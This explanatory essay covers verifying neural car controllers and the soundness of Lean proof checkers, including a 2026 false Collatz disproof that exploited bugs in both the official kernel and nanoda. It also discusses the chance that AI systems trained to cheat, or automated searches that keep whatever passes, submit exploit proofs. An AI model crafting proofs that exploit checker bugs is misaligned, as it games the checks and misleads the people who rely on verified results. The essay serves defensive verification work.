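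*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses KeYmaera X to prove that a car can avoid collisions with another car in its lane on a trip of any length. The proof allows the car's reaction time and braking force to vary within limits. The researchers also derived an arithmetic condition that any safe controller must meet, and applied it to neural networks trained to drive in a simulator. A vehicle can check the condition during a drive and override the network if it violates the condition, or a network verifier can try to prove beforehand that the network always meets it. The verifier found numerous counterexamples for two trained networks. Some of the problems arose because the simulator did not match the written specification.

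### Neural networks that steer

A neural network that steers a car multiplies and adds thousands of numbers to turn a camera image into a steering angle. A network verifier tries to prove that the angle stays within some range for every image in a set. Many of these verifiers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits.

Rounding can make such a proof wrong. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A verifier and a car's computer that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different results. The errors are normally much smaller than this, but they matter if the calculated angle is close to the limit.

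A verifier can keep rounding errors from invalidating its results by always rounding outwards, as Rizaldi's interval calculations do, or by producing a certificate that can be checked separately. *PICID* (2025) describes a network verifier that writes its proofs in the Alethe format, which a separate checker, Carcara, checks with exact arithmetic. Carcara has not been proved correct, but it is much smaller than PICID. Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors from the proof, though the computer in the car still rounds when it runs the network.

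In *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher applied a network verifier to driving in fog, at night and in low sun. They trained four small networks to steer a simulated car at 20 mph, two on a highway and two on a city road. For each road, they trained one network only on clear weather and the other on all the conditions. The car had 2.19 feet to spare on each side of its lane.

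At regular points along the route, they took a clear image and, for example, a foggy one from the same position. They then defined every mixture of the two as

clear + s × (foggy − clear), for s from 0 to 1

This leaves the verifier with one unknown, s, instead of thousands of separate pixels. A method called CROWN then calculated how far the steering could move from its clear-weather value for any s. A network passed if the average change along the route could not exceed 0.84 degrees, the constant error that would carry the car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds. Leaving out clear weather, where the change is zero by definition, the results were as follows:

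| Simulated drive | Passed verification | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in lane | 5 | 2 |
| Left the lane | 0 | 5 |

Every network that passed stayed in its lane. The two networks that did not pass but still stayed in lane would exceed the limit only if the fog or darkness varied from point to point in the worst possible way, which did not happen in the simulated drives.

Ghalan and colleagues emphasise two failures on the city road by the network trained only in clear weather. In fog, its average steering error was 69% of the limit at full strength but slightly over the limit at s = 0.41. In low sun, the error was 37% of the limit at full strength and 187% at s = 0.6. Checking only full strength would have passed a network that failed on the road. But the car left its lane at full strength, where the calculated error was acceptable, so the errors at intermediate strengths can't explain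 those failures. The limit on the average error seems to be an imperfect measure of whether the car will stay in its lane. Ghalan and colleagues also chose the figure of 1.85 seconds by looking at when cars left the lane on the highway, which makes the agreement there less impressive.

Proving that a neural network meets a condition does not prove that a car using the network is safe. That requires a second proof, which must use exactly the same condition. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) write in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that earlier work with KeYmaera X joined the two proofs by hand. Their system, Vehicle, lets engineers write the condition once, then translates it for a network verifier and for Rocq, Isabelle, Agda or Imandra.

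Their example is a car in a crosswind. In each time step, the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the current sensor reading, x₀, and the previous one, x₁, and returns a change in sideways velocity. The condition is that, for readings between −3.25 and 3.25,

|output + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

The safety proof uses the invariant that position + velocity + wind speed is always between −2 and 2. The next position is this sum plus the change in wind, so it lies between −3 and 3. The sensor reading therefore lies between −3.25 and 3.25, so the network's condition applies. In the new sum, everything cancels except twice the current sensor error, the previous sensor error and the network's deviation. Together these are less than 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 2, so the invariant still holds. By induction, the car never moves more than 3 units from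 the middle of the road.

Daggitt and colleagues completed this proof in all four proof assistants. It holds for any network that meets the condition, but the network verifier must still check whether a particular network does. Unless the verifier supplies a certificate, a rounding error in the verifier could undermine the whole result, even though a proof assistant has checked the rest.

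## Does a second, independent checker remove the single point of failure?

A certificate lets a simple program check the answer of a complicated solver. Proof assistants can apply the same idea to their own kernels. After the kernel accepts a proof, a separately written checker checks it again, so a false proof has to get past both. Lean has a well-developed system of this kind, but in the summer of 2026 two false proofs got past both its official kernel and nanoda, its main independent checker.

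### Turning a proof into a plain file

An independent checker should not have to run any of the proof author's code. Lean source files can contain programs that run while Lean reads them. Lean also loads its compiled proof files directly into memory, where a malformed file could do damage. The program lean4export therefore writes the finished definitions and proofs to a text file. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* calls this file a "narrow, inert channel" between the attacker and the checker, because it contains no executable code.

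The format is easy for programs to read but tedious for people. Every part of a formula has its own entry, and entries refer to one another by number. In Breitner's (2026) thread *Lean Kernel Arena*, a contributor counted 572 lines for the fact that n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. The file is that long because it also includes the definitions the fact depends on. The export of Mathlib takes up 5.9 gigabytes.

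### Checking that it is the right theorem

A valid proof is useless if it proves the wrong statement. Suppose a company wants an AI system to prove that the brake clamp stays within range. An engineer writes a challenge file, with `sorry`, Lean's word for a missing proof, where the proof should go:

```
def clamp (x max : Int) : Int :=
  if x < 0 then 0 else if x > max then max else x

theorem clamp_range (x max : Int) (h : 0 ≤ max) :
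    0 ≤ clamp x max ∧ clamp x max ≤ max := sorry
```

The AI system returns a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. The comparator tool then decides whether to accept it. According to the documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, it works as follows:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can change, and exports the results.
2. It checks that the theorem's statement, and every definition the statement uses, is the same in both exports.
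3. It checks that the proof uses only axioms the engineer has allowed.
4. It passes the exported solution to Lean's kernel and, if the engineer has switched this on, to nanoda.

The solution could redefine `clamp` so that it always returns 0, then prove a theorem that looks identical to the original. A reader could easily miss this in a long file, but in step 2 Comparator would detect that the two definitions of `clamp` differ.

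Comparator offers less protection when the challenge leaves a definition for the solution to fill in. For example, if an engineer asked for a speed limit below which a truck always stops in time, a limit of zero would satisfy the theorem. The documentation therefore requires an additional check of such answers, possibly by a person.

Comparator's guarantee depends on the official kernel being correct, unless the engineer also switches on nanoda, in which case only one of the two has to be correct. The sample configuration leaves nanoda off. Either way, the engineer must also trust the sandbox, the libraries that the challenge imports and comparator itself, and must have stated the theorem correctly. A second checker doesn't catch mistakes in any of these.

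The Lean manual reserves comparator for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes, but it also classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. By that definition, a manufacturer that accepts AI-written proofs about its brakes without reviewing them also has good reason to use comparator.

### Thirty-six checkers

Chris Bailey's nanoda is one of many Lean checkers. In January 2026, Breitner launched the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs Lean checkers on a shared set of exported proofs. It listed five checkers by late February and 36 on November 28, including programs in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. Two are versions of the official kernel, and several others are variants of one another.

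The Arena has 277 tests. A checker should reject 97 of them, which contain invalid proofs, and accept 150. The remaining 30 are unusual cases in which either answer is acceptable. The results for four of the checkers were:

| Checker | Language | Bad proofs rejected (of 97) | Good proofs accepted (of 150) | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | 97 | 150 | 33.7 minutes |
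| nanoda | Rust | 97 | 148 | 16 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 | 143 | 40.3 minutes |
| nano-lean | Rust | 97 | 150 | 63 seconds |

A second check therefore takes little time compared with writing the proof. Nanoda takes about half as long as the official kernel, and Bailey says this is because it has only one task.

The scores are less informative about soundness. Many of the bad tests exist because somebody had already found the corresponding bug, and developers repair their checkers until the tests pass. A perfect score shows only that a checker has none of the known faults the tests cover.

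### What a second checker is worth

Nanoda has caught real errors, including a bug in the official kernel's arithmetic in 2022. A second checker is useful for arithmetic because a program with its own code for large numbers would accept a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. According to the notes to Lean version 4.33.1, for example, a kernel that does not use the arithmetic library GMP will catch GMP's errors.

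How much a second checker helps depends on whether the two fail on the same proofs. If each misses one bad proof in 1,000 and their failures are independent, the probability that both miss a given bad proof is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 10% of each checker's failures have a cause that affects both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The shared causes alone let through 10% of one in 1,000, which is one in 10,000. The remaining failures are still independent, and they add less than one in a million. A third checker with the same weakness barely changes the result:

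| Share of failures with a common cause | Two checkers miss | Three checkers miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The difference matters for the automated searches described earlier, which keep whatever passes. If a search submits 10,000 bad proofs, the chance that at least one gets past two independent checkers is about 1%. If 10% of each checker's failures have a cause that also makes the other fail, the chance is nearly two-thirds.

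In March 2026, de Moura argued that an exploit against one Lean kernel fails against another. Events that summer tested the claim.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1.

On July 25, 2026, Kumar published his AI-assisted "disproof". Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a version of nanoda that was only a week old.

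The fault in Lean's kernel concerned nested types. Suppose a programmer defines a type `Tagged n A`, which holds one item of type A and has a tag, n. Nothing inside the type mentions the tag, which makes n a phantom parameter. The programmer then defines a tree whose branches have the type `Tagged n Tree`. The kernel makes a copy of `Tagged` with the particular tag and `Tree` filled in, and checks the copy. Because the tag doesn't appear in the copy, the kernel never checked what the programmer had written as the tag.

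Nanoda did check that spot, but it had a different gap. A proof can read a field from a record using an expression called a projection, which names the record's type and the field's position. Nanoda did not verify that the record had the named type. For example, the first field of a type C might be a proof of False, while the first field of a type W is a number. A checker that lets a projection read the first field of a W as though it were a C would accept the number as a proof of False.

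The disproof put such a projection in a place that Lean's official kernel never inspected. The old version of nanoda did inspect the projection, but accepted it.

An attacker usually can't combine two unrelated bugs to get a false proof past both checkers. If one trick fools only the official kernel and another fools only nanoda, a file that contains both fails, because each checker rejects the trick aimed at the other. The bug in nested types was worse than most because it let an attacker hide an expression from the official kernel, and that expression could exploit a bug in another checker. The release notes for Lean 4.32.2 warned users about this.

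Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed about a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Lean's developers fixed the kernel on July 28, an hour after Gopinathan reported the bug.

Both bugs were discovered within about a week of each other, and de Moura's account, which skybrian excerpts, gives two explanations for the timing. Kumar believes it was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model he used had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggests that AI models strong enough to find the bug had recently become available. If Breitner is right, the discoveries had a common cause even if the bugs are unrelated, and anyone who wants to attack several checkers at once can use the same models.

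The bugs may also be more closely related than they look. VulnCheck's public vulnerability entry, *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), attributes both omissions to Lean's kernel. According to the entry, the kernel also failed to check the type named in a projection against the record. Lean 4.33.0 did add a check on that name when comparing projections, but its developers described this as hardening, not as a soundness fix. If VulnCheck is right, the official kernel and the old nanoda shared one omission, and the official kernel had a second that nanoda did not have.

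De Moura addressed the second checker's failure in the same account, published on August 1. He wrote that checking with an independent kernel "still works", since the false proof required two distinct bugs in two implementations. He added that users need current versions of both. This fairly describes the Collatz case, because the repaired nanoda had closed the gap that the proof relied on, but it is a weaker claim than the one he made in March. An exploit against one kernel can also work against another if someone designs it to.

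### One mistake in both checkers

Three weeks after that reply, the release notes for Lean 4.33.1 described a false proof that didn't need such a combination. It exploited one of the three bugs OpenAI's models had found. The official kernel accepted the proof because of a faulty test called `is_prop`, and nanoda accepted it too.

The test checks whether something is a logical statement. The kernel needs this test because, as explained earlier, reading data out of a proof can lead to a contradiction.

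To apply `is_prop` to a term, the kernel works out the term's type and simplifies it. If the result is `Prop`, Lean's type of all statements, the term is a statement. If the simplification got stuck before reaching a definite answer, the kernel should have rejected the term. Instead, `is_prop` returned "no", so the kernel treated the term as ordinary data and let a proof read a value out of it. From there, the exploit derived False.

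The developers changed the test to reject terms whose type gets stuck. They then found a copy of the old test in another part of the kernel and corrected that too.

They believe that lean4lean, a third checker, does not have this bug. But lean4lean did have the nested-type bug behind the Collatz disproof, because its code for handling new types is a port of the official kernel's code. Each of the two alternative checkers therefore shared a different fault with the official one, which is a reason to run both, although a false proof that all three accept may still exist.

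### How often nanoda missed what the kernel missed

The eight soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed that summer give a rough measure of independence. According to the release notes, including the Lean notes to version 4.33.0 and the Lean notes to version 4.34.0, they divide as follows:

| What happens to a false proof | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Comparator stops it, even with only the official kernel | Temporary variables in opaque declarations, the name clash, the module fault |
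| Nanoda stops it | Types not recognised as possible statements, order-dependent comparison, the reference counter |
| It passed nanoda too | Unchecked parameters of nested types (with the old nanoda), `is_prop` |

Exporting the proof is valuable in itself because it stopped three of the eight bugs before any second kernel was involved. Of the other five, nanoda missed two, or one in its latest version.

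If the checkers were independent and nanoda missed one bad proof in 1,000, it would probably have caught all five. Taken at face value, a miss rate between one in five and two in five means that adding nanoda reduces the risk by a factor of about 2.5 to 5, instead of 1,000. Five bugs are too few for a reliable estimate. The exploits were also deliberate, and the Collatz proof was built to fool both checkers. But deliberate exploits are relevant to anyone who receives proofs from a stranger or from an AI system that training may have taught to cheat.

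### Separately written programs make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before Lean existed, in systems where separately written versions of a program vote on the output. Butler and Finelli's objection to such systems, described in the first section, concerned very low failure rates. At higher rates, an experiment can test whether the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, reports an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program determined from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs and compared its answers with a reference program's.

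Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students had worked separately, so copying does not explain this. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people went wrong in the same places. For example, several students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but sometimes differ at the limited precision the specification required.

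The Arena's results have a similar pattern. Nine of its 36 checkers accept at least one of the 97 bad proofs, for 29 errors in total. These errors fall on only 14 different proofs, compared with about 25 if they were scattered at random, and six checkers accept the same bad proof. This is partly because some checkers are variants of one program, including two pairs among those six. The difficulty of the material also seems to matter. Five tests with "nested" in their names account for 16 of the 29 errors, and the official kernel also failed on nested types in July.

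Proof checkers do have one advantage over the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. An interceptor or a brake controller has to act, so when its versions disagree, the system must choose between them, and a majority can be wrong. A company that checks a proof can require every checker to accept it. One correct checker is then enough to stop a false proof, even if all the others accept it. But this rule sometimes rejects valid proofs too. Lean4lean, for example, wrongly rejects seven of the Arena's 150 good proofs, and somebody would have to find out why.

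### Where Lean's checkers are not independent

Knight and Leveson's students had a common specification that was separate from any of their programs. For Lean, Breitner wrote when the Arena opened, there was "not much more to rely on for a specification than the official kernel". If the official kernel does something unusual, someone writing a new checker must decide whether the behaviour is a rule of Lean's logic or an accident of the implementation. Copying the behaviour makes the checkers agree, but if it is a bug, both will have it.

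On the Arena's first day, for example, nanoda allowed a declaration marked as a theorem even if its content was not a logical statement, and the official kernel did not. Breitner said that this could not lead to a proof of False but that checkers should probably agree about it, and Bailey added the check within the hour. The change was sensible, and by the end of February the Arena's tests had uncovered other faults in nanoda and lean4lean. But changing a checker to match the official kernel could spread a mistake if the kernel were wrong.

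The exported file can be another common cause of failure. It includes facts that Lean has already worked out, such as the rules for calculating with a new type, and a checker that accepts them without checking will repeat any error in them. Kiota, one of the newer checkers, recomputes some of these facts. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes it as written from scratch and "not a nanoda fork". Whether a checker was written independently matters more than how many checkers are on the list.

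Some checkers differ more deeply in design. Nanoda was immune to the reference-counter bug because it does not use Lean's runtime. Both nanoda and Breitner's lean-inductive-models, which rebuilds complicated types from simpler ones, caught both of OpenAI's exploits of the order-dependent comparison. A checker that avoids a difficult component can't have the usual bugs in it, though the translation can introduce new ones.

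### Using disagreement to find bugs

A second checker also helps before anyone attacks. The Lean (2026) slides from June point out that disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would reveal alone. Developers can run many checkers on the same proofs and investigate every difference in the results. This works even if the checkers share most failures, because the failures they don't share still show up as differences.

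But this method finds only bugs on which checkers differ. As developers fix those, the total number of bugs falls, but mistakes that every checker makes become a larger share of what remains. Years of agreement between two checkers would therefore be good evidence that few bugs remain, but weak evidence that those few are independent. Finding a mistake common to every checker requires comparing the checkers with something else, such as a written account of the logic.

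In the Collatz case, a one-week difference in the version of nanoda decided whether the false proof passed, so a manufacturer has reason to recheck its proofs as checkers are updated. An exported proof makes this easier. The manufacturer can store the file with the product's safety records and run new checkers on it as they appear, without rebuilding the original project or running its code, as long as the checkers still read the format. If a later checker rejects the file, the manufacturer learns of a possible problem, perhaps in time to correct the software.

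## Can a proof checker itself be proved correct?

A proof checker is a program, so people can specify it and prove it correct like any other program, as Keel's developers did for their certificate checker. Such a proof compares the checker with an exact account of the logic for every possible input, so it can reveal even a mistake that every existing checker makes.

A checker's natural specification is that it accepts a statement only if the statement follows from the rules of the logic. A user also needs those rules to be free of contradictions. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, treat these as separate questions because answering one doesn't answer the other. A program can implement contradictory rules without error, and even when the rules are sound, a bug can make the program accept proofs they don't allow, as happened with Lean's kernel in the Collatz case.

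### What Gödel's theorem rules out

In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. This is his second incompleteness theorem, and it applies to the logic of every proof assistant discussed here. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Gödel constructed a sentence, G, that means "this theory has no proof of G".
2. Suppose the theory proved G. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, which the theory can reproduce, so it would also prove that G has a proof. That contradicts G. A consistent theory therefore has no proof of G.
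3. The theory can reproduce step 2 as well. It proves "if this theory is consistent, then G has no proof", and "G has no proof" is just G.
4. If the theory also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which step 2 rules out.

Such a proof would be worth little in any case, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

The theorem still allows a theory to prove that a weaker theory is consistent, or to prove its own consistency with the help of an extra axiom. A theory can also prove that a program follows the theory's rules, which is an ordinary statement about a program.

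For most safety claims, the logic only has to be consistent. Suppose Lean's rules allowed a proof that the brake clamp never returns a value outside its range, even for a negative maximum. That theorem is false, and x = 3 with max = −5 is a counterexample. Lean can calculate the clamp's result for those numbers and prove that it is out of range. Lean would then have proved both a statement and its negation, so its rules would be inconsistent. Kang and Kim give this argument for any claim that a program never does something bad, provided that a finite run can expose a violation. Logicians call such claims Π₁. The argument doesn't cover a claim that a program will eventually finish, because no finite run can refute it.

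### Harrison's two proofs

In the 2006 work mentioned earlier, Harrison used HOL Light to study its own logic and took both approaches that Gödel's theorem allows.

One can show that a logic is consistent by building a model. Each type stands for a set, each term for a member of a set, and every rule derives only true statements from true statements. Since False is not true in the model, the rules can't prove it. The difficulty is finding a collection large enough to hold all the sets.

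Harrison was able to prove in HOL that HOL without its axiom of infinity, which provides an infinite type, is consistent. HOL Light's other types start from the two truth values. There are 2² = 4 functions from truth values to truth values, and 2⁴ = 16 functions from those four to truth values. Every type built this way is finite, so without the axiom, all the sets needed for the model fit into a collection no larger than the whole numbers, which full HOL can easily describe.

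With the axiom of infinity, HOL's types include the whole numbers, the sets of whole numbers, the sets of those sets, and so on, each larger than the one before. HOL can describe any of these types but has no type large enough to hold them all. Harrison added an axiom that such a type exists and used it to prove full HOL consistent. Standard set theory proves that a set of the required size exists, so anyone who accepts set theory has no special reason to doubt Harrison's axiom.

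Harrison also checked part of the program by rewriting the main functions of HOL Light's kernel in logic and proving that they produce only statements that are true in the model. He left out the functions that accept new definitions, where HOL88 and Isabelle had some of their soundness bugs. His proof was also about a hand-made copy of the code, so it did not cover the original OCaml text, the OCaml compiler or the memory management.

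### Candle: from the logic to machine code

Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues closed most of these gaps in 2022 with Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. They worked in HOL4, a related proof assistant, and built on CakeML, a dialect of ML with a formal definition and a verified compiler. The proof has five main parts:

1. **The logic.** They define a valid statement as one that is true in every suitable set-theoretic model. They prove that the inference rules lead only from valid statements to valid statements, and that the rules for definitions are safe.
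2. **The kernel.** They write the kernel as mathematical functions in HOL4 and prove that these functions return only theorems that the rules allow.
3. **The source code.** A tool translates the functions into CakeML. For each function, it also produces a HOL4 proof that the code computes the same results.
4. **The user's programs.** People who use HOL Light write their own ML programs, which run alongside the kernel. Abrahamsson and colleagues prove that no such program can make a theorem except by calling the kernel. Milner's design leaves this protection to ML's type checker.
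5. **The machine code.** The CakeML compiler has a proof, like CompCert's, that the compiled program behaves as the source code does, except that it may stop early if memory runs out. Candle includes the compiler because users type in new ML code as they work.

Together, these parts give a theorem about the machine code: every theorem that Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic.

The rule EQ_MP takes the theorems p = q and p and returns q. If a programmer forgot to check that the second theorem is p, the function would return q whenever it received p = q and any other theorem. No rule of the logic allows that, so the proof in part 2 would fail. If the source code were right but the compiler dropped the comparison, the proof in part 5 would fail.

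Part 5 also covers faults below the logic, because CakeML's proof includes its memory management and its arithmetic on large integers. Lean's overflowing reference counter was a memory management fault, and the errors in the GMP library were faults in large-integer arithmetic.

Some assumptions remain:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The hardware works | A faulty chip could skip a comparison |
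| The formal description of the processor is accurate | CompCert's description of the PowerPC left out a limit on one instruction |
| The operating system loads the program and passes on its output correctly | The user could see a different statement from the one Candle exported |
| The final theorem expresses what people want | The definition of "valid" could be wrong |
| A large enough collection of sets exists | The model would not exist, and validity would guarantee nothing |
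| HOL4 checked the proofs correctly | A soundness bug could hide a mistake in any of the five parts |

The fifth assumption is needed because HOL4 has essentially the same logic as HOL Light. By Gödel's limit, HOL4 can't prove that logic consistent without assuming something beyond it.

Candle does not directly help with the SAMS and seL4 proofs, which are in Isabelle. In 2021, Nipkow and Roßkopf described Isabelle's basic logic in Isabelle itself and verified a checker for its proof objects. They proved that the checker follows the logic's rules but did not prove that those rules are consistent.

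### MetaRocq and the assumption that simplification ends

Rocq's logic has far more built into it than HOL, so verifying its kernel is harder. The MetaRocq project, led by Matthieu Sozeau, describes Rocq's rules in Rocq and contains a type checker with a proof that it accepts only what those rules allow. A later version of the proof, published in 2025, also shows that the checker is complete, meaning it never rejects a term the rules allow.

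To compare two types, the checker simplifies both. Rocq accepts a function only if it terminates, so the MetaRocq team needed a guarantee that this simplification always ends. They assumed this property, called normalisation, as an axiom without proving it.

Normalisation, the property that every proof can be fully simplified, had to be assumed because it implies consistency. If there were a proof of False that relied on no assumptions, it could be fully simplified. A fully simplified proof of a statement of this kind must end with one of the rules for establishing that statement, but False has no such rules, so the proof can't exist. If Rocq could prove normalisation for its own full logic, it could therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids if Rocq is consistent.

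Carneiro (2026) points out in *Lean4Lean* that MetaRocq also assumes that the termination check for recursive functions works. This is a serious gap because that check has had at least 12 known faults, so the assumption was false for several released versions of Rocq. The verified checker also can't yet handle Rocq's standard library, because it lacks two features that the library uses. One of these is the mechanism that lost universe constraints between 2006 and 2019.

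The work has still exposed errors. A checker relies on the fact that removing an unused variable from the surrounding assumptions doesn't affect whether two terms are equal. This is hard to prove, even though it sounds obvious, and the attempt revealed a bug in Rocq.

### Lean4Lean

Carneiro first wrote lean4lean, a complete checker for Lean written in Lean, and then began to prove it correct. The MetaRocq team instead proved theorems about a checker that can't yet handle everyday Rocq.

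Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found a Lean term that keeps simplifying forever, so MetaRocq's axiom that simplification always ends would be false for Lean. Lean4lean instead stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls of its main functions, a limit high enough to check all of Mathlib.

Carneiro has proved three main facts about the checker's central functions:

- If the comparison function returns "equal", the rules make the two terms equal.
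- If the simplifier returns a result, that result is equal to the original term.
- If the checker assigns a type to a term, the rules give the term that type.

These theorems apply only when a function returns an answer, so a checker that rejected everything would satisfy them. In the Arena, lean4lean wrongly rejects seven valid files, which doesn't contradict any of the theorems.

The proof is unfinished in several areas:

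| Area | What is missing |
|---|---|
| New (inductive) types | A full account of which rules each declaration should create, and a proof that the checker creates them |
| Projections, which read a field from a record | A proof that the checker handles them correctly |
| Adding a declaration | A proof that the checks on new definitions and theorems are sufficient |
| Unique typing | A proof that any two types of the same term are equal |
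| Universe levels | A proof for an experimental way of comparing them |

Carneiro considers the third gap the most significant, because nobody can use a kernel without adding declarations to it. So far, his result covers a checker that works with a fixed set of definitions.

Carneiro's 2019 thesis contained a pen-and-paper proof of unique typing, but he has since found an error in the proof and now lists the statement as a conjecture. The thesis also showed that Lean's logic is consistent if set theory is consistent with the existence of certain very large sets, called inaccessible cardinals. That argument can be made without unique typing, so the error does not invalidate it. But Lean 4 has since gained features that the thesis did not cover, including built-in nested types.

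Five of the eight soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed in the summer of 2026 were in the official kernel's version of these unfinished areas. One of the five was the nested-type bug behind the Collatz disproof, and lean4lean had the same bug.

Another of the eight, the order-dependent comparison, was in an area that Carneiro's theorems cover, but they would not have exposed it. The kernel accepted only true equations, as those theorems require, and the bug did harm only when the kernel built recursion principles for new types. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes an exploit of this kind and notes that the affected kernels rebuilt the same faulty principle when they rechecked the exported proof. To rule out such a bug, a proof of the kernel's correctness has to cover its handling of new types as well as comparisons.

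### A bug that a failed proof exposed

Work on the unfinished proof has already revealed one soundness bug. Lean stores some facts with each expression that would be slow to recompute. One is a number that shows whether the expression contains variables that are still to be filled in. Because the number has only 20 bits, Carneiro had to prove that it never overflows, but he couldn't.

Lean did check for overflow, but it responded by printing an error message and continuing with the value zero, which meant "no variables". Carneiro turned this into a contradiction with a similar number that Lean stores for universe levels:

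1. Let f(u) = max(0, u). Levels are never negative, so f(u) is always u.
2. Apply f about 16.8 million times (2^24). The result still equals u, but the stored number overflows and Lean concludes that the expression contains no variable.
3. Replacing u with another level, v, should then make no difference. Lean therefore accepts that u = v for any two levels.
4. The two lowest levels belong to `Prop`, the type of statements, and `Type`, the type of ordinary data types. If they are equal, the whole numbers count as a statement and 0 and 1 as two proofs of it, so Lean treats them as equal.

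Testing would probably have missed this bug, because few people would think to try an expression with 16.8 million layers, but a proof has to cover expressions of every size.

Lean now crashes when the stored 20-bit number overflows, which prevents the exploit. However, Carneiro's proof still assumes that the stored number is always correct. This is false for enormous expressions, because the correct value can be 2^20 or more, and one can prove in Lean that a 20-bit number is always below 2^20. The program crashes before it can use such an expression, but Lean's logic doesn't account for the crash. Until Carneiro replaces the assumption, people have to judge for themselves that the proof doesn't rely on the contradiction.

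Lean4lean and the official kernel share the data structure that contained this bug. Carneiro sees their close resemblance as an advantage, because a proof about lean4lean is also evidence about the official kernel's C++ code. But Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says that lean4lean probably shares some of the official kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation".

The proof also covers only the Lean source code. Lean4lean depends on Lean's own compiler and runtime, so a fault like the overflowing reference counter could affect it even if every theorem about it were fully proved.

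### Making the rules simpler

Breitner's lean-inductive-models makes the hardest unfinished area smaller by translating complicated types into simpler ones. Take two properties of whole numbers, each defined in terms of the other:

- 0 is even, and if n is odd, n + 1 is even.
- If n is even, n + 1 is odd.

A single property, P(b, n), can replace the separate definitions of "even" and "odd", where b is "true" for even and "false" for odd. It has two rules: P(true, 0) holds, and if P(b, n) holds, so does P(not b, n + 1). "n is even" then means P(true, n). A tree that contains a list of trees becomes two types, trees and lists of trees, which refer to each other and can be merged in the same way.

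Lean 3 handled such declarations by translation, according to Carneiro, and Lean 4 moved this handling into the kernel for speed. Participants in a Zulip discussion raised the idea of moving it out again (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024). Breitner's tool goes further by reducing every type to the five basic types mentioned earlier. If a translation is wrong, the tool's proof of some rule should fail.

The approach doesn't seem to slow checking much. The Lean Kernel Arena lists a checker called ind-models, apparently based on this tool, that takes about 7% longer than the official kernel to check Mathlib. It rejects all 97 bad proofs and accepts all 150 good ones.

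A correctness proof for such a checker would have to fully describe only five types, instead of every declaration that Lean allows. It would also have to show that a proof about the original type remains valid for the translated one.

De Moura has since announced that Lean ships with verified kernels. As with lean4lean, the value of any such kernel depends on whether its proof covers new types and added declarations, what the proof assumes, and whether it extends to the compiled program.

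### Who checks the checker's checker?

Candle's proof depends on HOL4. Somebody could verify HOL4 in another prover, but that prover could also have a bug. Kang and Kim explain that proving the logic consistent leads to a similar regress, because each consistency proof needs a stronger theory, whose own consistency is then in question.

The regress rules out certainty, but each step can still make an undetected error much less likely. An attacker who discovers how to prove False in HOL4 can't use that against Candle, which is a different program and won't accept HOL4's theorems. The attacker needs a bug in Candle itself, which could exist only if one of the assumptions in the table fails. For example, a HOL4 bug might have let through a false step in Candle's correctness proof exactly where Candle is faulty. That proof was finished before the attack, so the attacker can't adapt it.

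If there is a one in ten chance that an unverified kernel has a soundness bug, and a one in 100 chance that a faulty prover would miss it, the risk of an undetected bug is one in 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, and they apply only if the people who wrote the correctness proof were trying to find mistakes. The second risk would be higher if an automated search produced the proof and kept whatever the prover accepted. A proof about a checker therefore deserves at least as much rechecking as the proofs the checker will examine.

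Verifying a checker in its own proof assistant gives weaker protection, because one bug could affect both the checker and the proof about it. It is still useful, because someone who honestly tries to prove a false statement normally gets stuck, as Carneiro did.

A correctness proof can also catch mistakes that a second checker would repeat. Candle's proof must show that each rule preserves truth in a set-theoretic model that was not derived from the kernel's code. If a rule lacks a necessary condition, the proof fails, even if other checkers omit the same condition.

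Jared Davis's Milawa, from 2009, uses a chain of proofs to add features safely. A simple checker first checks a proof that a more powerful checker accepts only statements the simple one could also prove. The more powerful checker then takes over and checks a similar proof about the next one. Each new checker can work faster or accept larger steps, but users don't have to trust any additional rules.

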